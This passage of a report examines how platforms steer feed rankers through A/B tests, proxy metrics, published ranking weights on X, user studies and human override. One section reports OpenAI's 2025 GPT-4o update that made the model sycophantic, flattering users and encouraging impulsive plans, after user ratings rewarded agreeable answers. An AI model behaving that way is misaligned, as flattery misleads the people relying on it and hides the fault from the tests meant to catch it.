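Dooskin also asked 15 experts to predict the winners of real website tests. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.53 for agreement with each other and about 0 for agreement with the actual results. An AI model that judged 330 tests from screenshots scored 0.14, but its score on the statistically significant results alone was not distinguishable from chance. Predictions based on which kinds of change had usually won before scored 0.015.

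Dooskin's company sells AI predictions of such tests, so it had a reason to make the human experts look bad but none to exaggerate how badly the AI did. An engineer forecasting a change to a familiar ranker also has more information than someone judging a stranger's web page. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people who have seen many launches can forecast the next one.

### Control without understanding

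A company that forecasts poorly can still get what it wants by trying many things and keeping what works. Suppose each idea has an independent 10% chance of being an improvement and testing always identifies the improvements. If the company tests 50 ideas, the chance that it finds no improvement is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it can expect to make progress without knowing in advance which ideas will work.

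*MLE Agents* (2026) describes a search of this kind on a large recommender. An AI agent completed 1,097 trials of changes to the model and kept 325 of them, based on metrics calculated without live users. On real traffic, the resulting model did significantly better than the existing one on both primary metrics. Nobody had to know in advance which changes would help. If control means setting a goal and reliably achieving it, this looks like control of those two metrics with very little understanding.

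This only works when progress toward the goal is measured promptly and often. Even then, the results are often unclear. Spotify, for example, gets a result it can act on from about 64% of its experiments.

Some effects appear only after a short test has ended. Rydberg describes changes that people like at first but tire of within weeks. A longer test can catch these. But if a feed affects how children turn out as adults, the platform will have changed it thousands of times before anyone finds out.

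Other effects are too rare for most platforms to test for. By a rule of thumb from Kohavi and colleagues, detecting a 10% relative change in something that 3.7% of visitors do takes about 42,000 people in each group. Detecting the same relative change in a harm that affects one user in 100,000 would take about 160 million people in each group, which only the largest platforms could supply.

Still other effects go undetected because nobody measures them, like trust in the engagement example. Rydberg gives the example of a launch that lowers an unwatched metric by 0.2%. Fifty such launches would lower it by almost 10%, and each could have looked like a success.

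In all these cases, someone has to know beforehand what a change is likely to do. Most of what they need to know is about people, such as how teenagers respond to dieting videos, and they could not learn it from even a complete account of the model's weights. Steering by feedback also depends on such knowledge, because someone has to decide what to measure. Spotify requires every experiment to monitor certain metrics, including app stability, but these can only reveal the kinds of problem that someone thought of in advance.

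A person can control a system without understanding how its model works, but they need some idea of what the system could do to people, and that idea has to be right. In one of Dooskin's tests, two panels of AI judges cast all 36 votes for a signup process that drew visitors in gradually, but the plain signup page won the test.

### Who understands what now

Engineers understand the design best, though each usually knows only part of it. They can inspect individual decisions and monitor the model's overall performance. They are much less able to predict how a change will affect people. Girija and colleagues write that at YouTube, finding the full effect of a new prediction requires retraining the models that use it and serving the new versions to users.

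Owners know the goal they set and see the overall results. Spotify can compare win rates across its divisions, but 58 teams ran 520 experiments in a year on its mobile home screen alone, far more than an executive could follow closely. Owners may also not know whether they set the right goal. YouTube chose watch time more than a decade ago, and Gamba and colleagues note that researchers have yet to settle whether it reflects what viewers value in retrospect. It is harder to establish what executives privately understand, since most of the public evidence comes from the companies.

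Users understand the design least. Gamba and colleagues write that outsiders have no access to the retrieval logic or ranking models of the large platforms. X's published code is a partial exception, but few users could understand it. Users do know whether they regret an evening of scrolling, and a platform has to ask them to learn this.

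## Steering by controlled experiment

A platform that cannot forecast how users will react to a change can try it on some of them first. In a controlled experiment, or A/B test, one randomly chosen group gets the new version while another keeps the old one, and engineers compare the results. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 such tests a year.

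### From proposal to launch

Suppose a team wants to double the weight on replies because it thinks more users will then write posts of their own. At present, 5% of users write a post in a typical two-week period. Before the test, the team chooses the metrics it will use to decide whether to adopt the change. Software then randomly assigns each user to the current weight or the doubled one, so the two groups differ only in that weight, apart from chance. A holiday during the test affects both groups alike. An experiment can therefore show that a change caused an effect even if nobody understands how.

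Random assignment can go wrong, so engineers check the sizes of the groups. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues describe a test at the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, in which rounding the corners of a donation box seemed to have an effect of −15%, which the staff found too large to believe. An outside statistician noticed that the new version's share of the data, which should have stayed at 50%, had swung between 50% and 100% because of a bug.

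A team usually watches several metrics, since a change can improve one thing and damage another. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, sort Spotify's metrics into four kinds:

| Kind of metric | Question for the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Did it improve? | Minutes of music played |
| Guardrail | Can the team rule out a loss larger than a set margin? | Minutes of podcasts played |
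| Deterioration | Is there evidence that it got worse? | Share of users whose app crashed |
| Quality | Was the test itself sound? | Whether the groups have the intended sizes |

The margin on a guardrail is the loss a team is willing to risk. It has to be larger than zero, because no test can show that a loss is exactly zero.

When the test ends, engineers check whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would usually produce. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. Spotify combines the results for all the metrics into a standard recommendation on whether to launch, but the metrics are rarely the only basis for the decision. In *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), industry participants agreed that launch decisions also depend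 on costs and benefits that the metrics leave out.

The platform then releases a successful change in stages, perhaps to 5% of users, then half, then everyone, so that a serious fault reaches few people before someone notices it. It may also keep a small random group, called a long-term holdout, on the old version for months or years. Comparing this group with everyone else shows whether the effect lasts.

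### How many users a test needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the metric across users, δ the smallest difference the team wants to detect, and n the number of users in each group. The difference between the two group averages varies by chance, with a standard error of σ√(2/n). A result is significant if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real effect of size δ to pass that threshold 80% of the time, δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which engineers round up:

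n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

The chance of detecting a real effect of size δ is the test's power, and 80% is the usual target.

If the metric is the share p of users who do something, then σ² = p(1 − p). In the reply example, p is 5% and σ² is 0.0475. For a 1% relative change, from 5% to 5.05%, δ is 0.0005, so each group needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0005², or about 3 million users.

| Share of users affected | Relative change to detect | Users needed in each group |
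|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30,000 |
| 5% | 1% | 3 million |
| 5% | 0.3% | 34 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 160 million |

Small changes matter because most real effects are small. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues put typical effects under 1% and cite an analysis of thousands of experiments at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which effects rarely exceeded 0.3%.

For rare events, the number of cases matters more than the number of users. The formula implies that each group must contain about 16/r² cases, where r is the relative change. Detecting a 10% change in a rare harm therefore requires about 1,600 cases in each group. If a change to the system doubled the harm, roughly two million users per group would be enough to detect it. Large platforms can thus detect a sharp rise in a rare harm, provided they record cases of it.

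A test that is too small can miss real effects and can also give misleading results. A 2023 article in a marketing journal reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on the websites of SeaWorld Orlando and two Norwegian retail chains, with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users in each test. They estimated increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. In a small test, an estimated effect must be very large to be statistically significant, so significant results exaggerate the true effect, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

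### Apparent wins that are false

Even a large test sometimes favors a change that does nothing. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good and 900 have no effect. With 80% power, it detects 80 of the good ones. Of the 900 with no effect, 2.5% show a significant improvement by luck, which adds 22 or 23 false wins. About 22% of all apparent wins are therefore false. Kohavi and colleagues (2022) show that with only 20% power the figure rises to 53%, because the company detects only 20 of the good ideas but gets the same number of false wins.

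Real tests give similar results. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimated that between 18% and 25% of the findings significant at the 5% level reflected no effect, mainly because so many of the tested changes did nothing.

A stricter threshold of 1% would leave the same company with only four or five false wins alongside its 80 real ones, but the company would need about 50% more users to keep the same statistical power. Kohavi has described a compromise that needs fewer users, in which Airbnb's search team used a 1% threshold and repeated any test with a p-value between 1% and 10%.

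These false wins are less harmful than they may seem, because a change that has no effect on the metric doesn't make it worse. But the team learns something false about its users, and the change may still affect something that nobody was testing.

Guardrails create the opposite problem. Suppose a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrail tests. It then has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues show that each test needs more power as a team adds guardrails, so the experiment needs more users.

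### When the two groups affect each other

This arithmetic assumes that the version one group gets has no effect on the other group, which is often untrue on a feed. If users in the new group reply more, their friends in the old group receive more replies and may start posting more too. The groups then look more alike than they would on separate platforms, and the test understates the effect.

Such interference can also inflate a result. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) mentions tests that boost the ranking of 1% of new content. A boosted post can rise past the other 99% of new posts, but if the platform boosted every new post, each could rise only past older ones.

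Tests of recommenders can also mislead because engineers often retrain both versions during the test on the pooled reactions of both groups, so each version learns from items that the other showed. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, named the resulting error symbiosis bias. They looked for it in a test on a recommender with millions of users, which assigned whole countries to either the old version or a new one that promoted recently published items. People in countries with the old version also began viewing more of these items, especially where their viewing overlapped more with that of countries with the new version. The old version had apparently learned from those countries which new items people liked. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof. In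 their simulations, where the true rate was known, the worst cases overstated how often people accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

An exaggerated result does little damage if the better version still wins, but Li and colleagues proved that the better version sometimes loses. In an invented example, a recommender has two kinds of video, which users click 5% and 6% of the time. A "greedy" version always shows the kind with the better record so far. If the better kind has an unlucky start, the greedy version may never show it again, and it then loses about 10,000 clicks per million videos. A second version chooses at random 1% of the time. It soon finds the better kind, and its random choices lose about 50 clicks per million videos.

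If the platform tests these versions together on shared data, the greedy one learns which kind is better from the other's random choices, without losing any clicks to random choices of its own. It wins the test by about 50 clicks per million, so the platform launches it to everyone. After that, no version is exploring.

Li and colleagues propose a check that fits into a gradual rollout. If overall results get worse as more users move to the apparent winner, the test may have picked the wrong version. They also found that the test still correctly identifies the worse version when its flaw is exploring too much. Their proofs concern simplified algorithms, so they establish that a test can choose the wrong recommender but not how often this happens.

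Shared data can also make the old version look worse than it is. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which the new version uses an input that the old one lacks. Suppose the new version has location data and shows long videos only to people at home. Long videos then do very well in the pooled records, so the old version, which lacks location data, starts showing them to people on trains. Training each version only on its own records removed the problem in the simulation but left less data for each.

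Brennan and colleagues point out that this remedy can introduce another bias, because having less data harms some algorithms more than others. Assigning whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, avoids this bias, but the results are less precise, and some interference remains because the clusters are never fully separate.

### Effects that arrive late

A short test overstates the value of changes that people soon tire of, and it misses effects that build up slowly.

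Google's work on search advertising gives an old but clear example of a slow effect. Showing more ads raises revenue at once, but if the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% immediately, and users' tendency to click later falls by 8%. Revenue ends up at 96.6% of its original level (1.05 × 0.92), although a two-week test would have shown a gain.

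Running the test for longer mixes what users have learned with changes in the ads' immediate effect, which varies with the season and with other launches. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to isolate the learning. In the first, Google ended the test by giving both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking then had to come from what the groups had seen before. The second gave results while the test was still running. Each day, Google showed the new version to a new random set of users who normally had the old one, and compared their clicking with that of users who had been seeing the new version for weeks. Both sets saw the same version that day, so a difference reflected learning.

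Most of these studies lasted about three months. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. They also learned to predict some long-term effects from early measurements, though the effects of changes to page layout were much harder to model.

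Long tests are still unusual. *Evaluating for the long term* found at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Airbnb typically tests pricing algorithms for four months. Platforms usually run a short test and extrapolate, which may often work. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a long test at WeChat Search, with about 666,000 users in each group, in which the benefit of a new feature shrank slightly and then held steady, so WeChat launched it. The service ran only two such tests during the period studied because they are expensive. Google could extrapolate because it had already run long studies of similar changes. A platform would need to do the same before it could use two weeks of clicks to predict how a feed affects teenagers' sleep.

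### Harms that nobody measures

A longer test doesn't help if no metric captures the harm. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, and that the company's other evaluations generally looked good, but no evaluation it used for launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

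Users' approval was probably part of the problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and later acknowledged that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. It also used these ratings to judge A/B tests. If people rate flattering answers higher, a more flattering model will look like an improvement in those tests.

The testers' unease turned out to be better evidence than the experiment. The case supports treating such vague doubts as a reason to measure something new before launching. It doesn't show that intuition should usually override experiments, because companies also overrule many doubts that come to nothing, and those cases go unreported.

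OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Testing changes one at a time can miss a combined effect even when every individual result is correct.

### What many small steps add up to

The case for steering by experiment is strong when the experiments measure what the owner cares about. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues report that Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments in a year and a half and raised its conversion rate by 6% in total. The average successful change added only 0.3%, so about twenty of them would produce that gain. The team could find them without a theory of how travelers choose a place to stay.

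The case is weaker for anything the team is not trying to raise, because small losses can add up even in a metric that has a guardrail. Suppose a platform launches a change only if a test, at the 5% level, rules out a loss of more than 1% in the share of users who say they are satisfied. The test is large enough that a harmless change passes 80% of the time. A change whose true effect is to lower satisfaction by 0.3% then passes slightly more than half the time. If engineers propose 100 such changes, all of which improve the success metric, about 54 will launch and satisfaction will fall by about 15%, even though everyone followed the rules and no one decided to lower it.

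Gains and losses in satisfaction would roughly cancel if they came at random. Losses build up when the changes that raise the success metric also tend to lower satisfaction, because the team keeps selecting those changes. Giving replies more weight could have this effect if posts that start arguments get the most replies.

Executives chose the direction insofar as they picked the success metric, and that makes them responsible for consequences they could foresee. They also set the margin, but the 15% fall appears in none of the 54 results that someone approved. A tighter margin would have limited the fall, but halving the margin quadruples the number of users each test needs.

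A long-term holdout is a better defense, because it measures the combined effect of all the launches against the old version. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used one at Facebook that had kept ads out of some users' feeds for years. The working-paper version puts this group at a random 0.5% of all users. The researchers measured how much 53,083 people, with and without ads, valued access to Facebook, and found no significant difference between the two groups. More than half of the researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and the ad-free group still saw a few ads. The study nonetheless shows that holdouts can answer questions nobody had in mind at the start. In his slides on the study, Collis says that the team "stumbled upon" the experiment.

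*SQR* (2018), a guide to staged launches, gives weaker support to long-term holdouts. It observes that most end without anyone learning anything, and recommends them only where the team has a clear question. This advice is sensible for a single feature but poor for detecting gradual drift, which is a problem because nobody has thought to ask about it.

Holdouts have more serious limits. They measure the combined effect of the 54 launches but don't show which ones to undo. They are also small, which makes differences in rare harms hard to detect. On a platform with a billion users, a 0.5% holdout has five million people, and a harm that affects one in 100,000 would affect about fifty of them. The rate among everyone else would have to differ by around 40% for the platform to detect the difference reliably.

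The people in the holdout also share the platform with everyone else. They read posts by authors who have adapted to the new ranking, and they argue with people who have spent years on the new feed. If the launches make public debate angrier for both groups, the comparison may show no difference.

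## Choosing what the system optimizes

An experiment can show which version of a feed does better on a metric, but someone has to choose the metric. Engineers also have to decide which posts the ranker should favor, which they do largely through the weights in the scoring formula.

### How weights decide the order

Suppose two posts are competing for the top place in one user's feed. Post A is a friend's photo of a new puppy, and post B is a stranger's provocative remark about an election. The model predicts that the user will react with these probabilities:

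| | Like | Reply | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

The order depends on the weights:

| Weights on likes, replies and reports | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 |
| 1, 10 and 0 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 |
| 1, 10 and −100 | 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 | 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.14 |

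With a weight of 1 on likes and none on reports, post B overtakes post A once the weight on replies passes 3. If the weight on replies is 10, A regains the lead once the weight on reports falls below about −78. The predictions stay the same throughout. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling all of them would leave every feed in the same order.

A formula can also include factors other than reactions. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on recommenders and authenticity, reproduces a simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The formula gives a weight of 1 to likes, 3 to comments and 10 to shares, and subtracts 10 times the probability that the post is clickbait and 7 times the probability that it is low-quality news. An owner can therefore use the formula to favor quality, if software can recognize it.

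### The weights that X published

Twitter's March 2023 code release included the weights for user actions. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of the code, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Another reading, *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, puts the weight on a report at roughly −369.

Elon Musk, who owns X, later said that the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. The code that X released in May 2026 still contained a weighted sum of 22 actions, according to Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter whose writer had assumed that nobody set weights any more. X published the weights in August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by a blogger who went through the code with the help of AI, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying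 a post's link and −234 for a report. The reply weight had thus fallen from 27 times the like weight to 10 times, though the comparison is rough because X had also replaced the model that makes the predictions.

Engineers set the weights partly to allow for how often people do each thing, since a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score much. The weights therefore aren't a list of X's priorities. Suppose a typical post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.3% chance of a reply. The like then adds 0.025 to the score and the reply only 0.015, despite its larger weight. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, but the formula multiplies the weight by the chance that this particular reader will report the post, rather than by the number of reports.

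Still, the report weight is large enough to determine whether A or B scores higher in this example. Under the August weights, B would score 0.17 and A 0.10 if nobody reported posts. With reports included, B scores lower than A if this reader's chance of reporting B exceeds about 1 in 2,000.

The weights keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 late in the year. Mick takes this to mean that "not interested" penalizes a post more than before. But he also puts the weight on a like at 0.708 by then. If he and the blogger are both right, the penalty grew in absolute terms but fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times, so whether X became stricter about unwanted posts depends on which measure one uses.

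### From the owner's aim to the feed

An owner may want people to enjoy the app, but the logs don't record enjoyment, so the owner picks a proxy metric, such as the time people spend in the app. That metric can't score a single post, so engineers choose a training target that the logs record for each post, such as the seconds a user spends looking at the post. The ranker's behavior then depends on both that target and the posts people happen to write.

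Each step can go wrong separately. Time in the app may rise because people enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop. Seconds per post may rise while total time falls, if long posts tire people out. A model that predicts seconds accurately today may favor padded stories next month, once authors notice what does well.

On one account, YouTube moved from clicks to watch time to repair the first of these steps. Gamba and colleagues describe two explanations for the move. One is that clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, whereas watch time was a better sign of quality because disappointed viewers soon stop watching. The other is that longer viewing means more advertisements, and YouTube was then trying to make its advertising business work at scale. The explanations can both be true, but they would lead to different decisions if YouTube found that viewers regretted the videos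 they watched longest.

Platforms can also survey users. In a 2021 post, YouTube's Cristos Goodrow described surveys that ask viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. Since few people answer, YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would give. This comes closer to measuring what viewers think of a video, but the ranker then relies on predicted ratings. Platforms can also optimize for retention, meaning whether users come back. Retention is harder to inflate with a misleading title and matters directly to the business. But it produces only one result per user over weeks, which reveals little about the effect of any one post among a thousand, and people also come back to things they wish they could quit.

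The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways this happens.

In the mildest form of Goodhart's law, called regressional, the proxy includes something besides the aim. Suppose watch time is the sum of how much people value a video and how hard it is to stop watching. If the two are independent and follow the same normal distribution, then on average only half of a top video's lead in watch time reflects value. Ranking by watch time still finds better videos, so Goodhart's law doesn't make every proxy useless.

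The other variants can do more damage. A relationship may hold in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. People who watch for forty minutes may be happier than those who watch for ten, but six hours is probably worse. The relationship also may not be causal. If friends' posts bring both replies and satisfaction, the two will rise together in the logs, but getting more replies by showing arguments won't make anyone more satisfied. Finally, other people may exploit the metric, as some do by ending every post with a question to get replies.

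These problems need different remedies. Mick reports that X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply and that, in X's words, "Predicted replies are not counted" when ranking them. He could not confirm that the rule is in use because one switch is missing from the public code. Such a rule might deal with authors who fish for replies, but it would do nothing about a sincere post that starts a bitter argument.

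### Engagement against what users say they want

Brown uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it to explain why engagement is a weak target. Someone may want to read one more angry thread and also wish they didn't want to. A click records only the first desire. Researchers can test whether this conflict is common enough on a feed to matter.

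Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranker in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They registered their plan in advance, compared the ranker's feed with one ordered from newest to oldest, and asked users about the posts. The ranker amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the ranker selected.

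Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if the platform ranked posts by what users said they wanted. The resulting feeds had less angry, partisan and hostile content, but possibly more content that agreed with what users already believed. Using stated preferences as a proxy may therefore have its own side effect, at least for an owner who wants people to see opposing views.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that X's "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them (explained in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). They had 715 American users fill in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. A browser extension collected each user's "For You" feed and their "Following"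 feed, which holds posts from accounts they chose to follow, and the researchers rated the values those posts expressed.

Epstein suspects that the mismatch comes from replies, which make up under 7% of interactions but have a much larger weight than likes. People often reply to posts that anger them. The study observed existing feeds without varying the weights, so it cannot establish how much replies contribute. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed with Epstein, saying that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait and that in July X had given it "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

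The code seems to show a smaller change. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, when an author and a reader follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for the author's original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. That would still be enough to put A ahead in the example, because A's score before reports would rise from 0.10 to 0.25, compared with B's 0.17. The bonus doesn't lower the scores of strangers' angry posts, so it works only when friends have posted something the reader is likely to answer. Bier, a former executive describing his company's own fix, said that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Engadget's reporter saw no improvement, but that is only one user's experience.

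A field experiment gives stronger evidence of how a ranker affects people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and shifted political opinions toward more conservative positions. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. Because the X experiment compared whole feeds, it cannot separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the rest of the ranker.

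### Objectives written in words

A language model makes it possible to rank posts by qualities that users' reactions don't capture. A designer writes an instruction, such as "prefer posts that help people understand a disagreement", and the model rates how well each post fits it. The software can sort posts by these ratings or add them to the ranking formula as another term.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a version of this. A language model labeled posts on X for the values they expressed, and participants set up feeds that ranked posts by the values they cared about. The resulting order did not correlate with X's engagement order. The study concludes that current rankers do not reflect the values users want to see. That may be right, and the findings of Epstein and colleagues support it, but noisy labels would also produce a correlation near zero.

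The re-ranked feeds also expressed more of every value, measured by adding up the labels and giving more weight to posts near the top. But the ranking was based on labels from the same model, so the increase shows that the re-ranking worked as its designers intended, not that participants were better off with the new feed.

*Why do our algorithms want to talk to us?* (Vicente, 2026) describes platforms' gradual move toward feeds that users can instruct in conversation, beginning with a feature for choosing topics that the head of Instagram presented in October 2025. One tester thought the feature might reduce endless scrolling, but Vicente suspected the opposite, since a well-tuned feed may be harder to stop scrolling. A platform can follow a user's instruction and still rank the matching posts by how long they will hold the user's attention.

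Executives who could make nothing of a reply weight of 13.5 can read an objective written in words and argue about it. But the model has to interpret those words, and its interpretation becomes the proxy for what the owner wants. A new version of the model may apply "help people understand" differently even if nobody edits the instruction. Authors can also learn to write posts that the model rates highly. And when one post is more informative and another is more entertaining, somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each quality.

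Some preferences apply to a whole feed rather than to single posts. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, judged feeds as wholes, for example by whether they contained a balance of perspectives. They also traded trustworthiness against relevance rather than trying to maximize either. Scoring posts one at a time cannot produce balance, however good the instruction is. X handles part of this in a separate step after scoring, where a single setting, currently 0.65, controls how much variety counts relative to a high score.

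### Whether the metric is the owner's only lever

A weight affects the score of every post for every user. This reach is the best argument for the view that choosing the metric is the owner's only remaining means of control if engineers cannot predict what a change will do to people and staff cannot look at every post. The metric also determines which experiments count as successes, so it affects the work of teams whose names the executives may not know.

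But the published code contains many other ways to control what people see. X lowers the scores of an author's second and third posts to 62.5% and 43.75% of their original values, and it can lift a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* describes how the 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers. Unlike weights, separate visibility rules can remove a post altogether, however much engagement the system predicts for it.

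People can also influence what the system promotes by changing how it selects candidates for scoring. In October 2026, Musk announced a model trained to find posts that people read to the end, along with a better predictor of how long they will look at a post, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The model for finding posts affects which ones reach the scoring stage, and the scoring weights affect only those posts.

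Owners also have less freedom over the metric than the formula suggests. They can enter any number, but their choice affects revenue, and users may leave for a rival whose feed is more absorbing. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithmic feed increased engagement, so an owner who depends on advertising would probably lose some revenue by giving it up. Musk accompanied his October announcement with a chart of the seconds people spend on X each day, which he said was reaching new highs almost daily. These pressures limit the choice but don't fully determine it. Google, for example, found that it could halve the advertisements on its mobile search pages and still benefit overall.

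The more serious objection is that a metric doesn't determine behavior. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that X's political slant is no longer written into the code. It says the model learned from past reactions that posts with many likes and replies interest other people, and that populist and right-wing actors get a disproportionate share of those reactions through insults and emotional content. This is more a proposed mechanism than a measurement, and the 2023 experiment can't confirm it because X has since replaced the model. But a feed could plausibly acquire a slant this way that appears in none of its weights, and the same weights could produce a different slant if different people were posting.

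The metric is probably the means of control with the widest effect, but it isn't the only one. An owner who sets it chooses which posts the system favors, and has much less say over what people post.

Mistakes in the objective are hard to avoid, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained that they matter most when a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people cannot get the information to intervene before the action is complete. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that anyone who uses such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This implies that a slightly wrong purpose is tolerable where people can notice the error and correct it.

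Engineers can change a weight in a feed's ranker while it is running, but some effects may outlast the correction. The shift in political opinion that Gauthier and colleagues found persisted after users returned to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). Correction also requires someone to notice the error, and a test that uses the same flawed metric can hide it, as users' ratings probably did for OpenAI's flattering model.

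## Overriding decisions: staff, reviewers and users

People can prevent some of the harm from a platform's flawed objective by catching the ranker's bad decisions and overriding them, which means replacing or blocking them. An override can apply to one post or to millions, and it can last an hour or be permanent.

### Kinds of intervention

A bank that screens loan applications with software can have a person check each result before it takes effect, or it can let the software decide and give rejected applicants someone to appeal to. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) explain in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides for both. The regulation generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a person normally has to intervene before they take effect.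 It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person affected has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorizes. Under the first two exceptions, the person affected can ask for human review afterwards and contest the result.

Levitina (2024) writes in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that in both cases the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If the reviewer merely applies the software's output, the decision still counts as automated.

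Reviewing decisions in advance can prevent harm, but it slows down every decision. Reviewing them on request takes less work, but it helps only people who know that something went wrong and complain. A feed ranker makes a new list each time someone opens the app, so nobody can check the lists in advance. Staff have to change how the ranker treats certain posts while it is running, or deal with individual posts after people have seen them.

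Interventions also differ in how long they last. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses "intervention" only for temporary changes, after which the system goes back to normal. His example is an office coffee machine with a knob for adding more water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it affects only one cup, but a reconfiguration if it weakens every later cup, including other people's.

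An intervention also differs from an emergency stop. Some truck drivers switch off their automatic braking near highway entrances, where cars cutting in can trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that pauses the braking for a set time.

He sorts interventions into six levels according to how much planning they take. His examples come from cars, smart homes and warehouses, but the levels also fit a feed:

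| Level | What the person does | An invented example on a feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects or pauses a decision | A reviewer holds back a post until the facts are clearer |
| 2 | Changes the decision or takes over | A reviewer replaces a warning label with a milder one |
| 3 | Changes data or a rule for the current case | An engineer exempts one charity appeal from a spam rule |
| 4 | Changes a rule to see what happens | An engineer loosens the spam rule for an hour and studies what gets through |
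| 5 | Changes a rule for a future period or type of case | A team lowers the scores of new accounts during election week |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes | A team slows the spread of a rumor in the feed, search and notifications at once |

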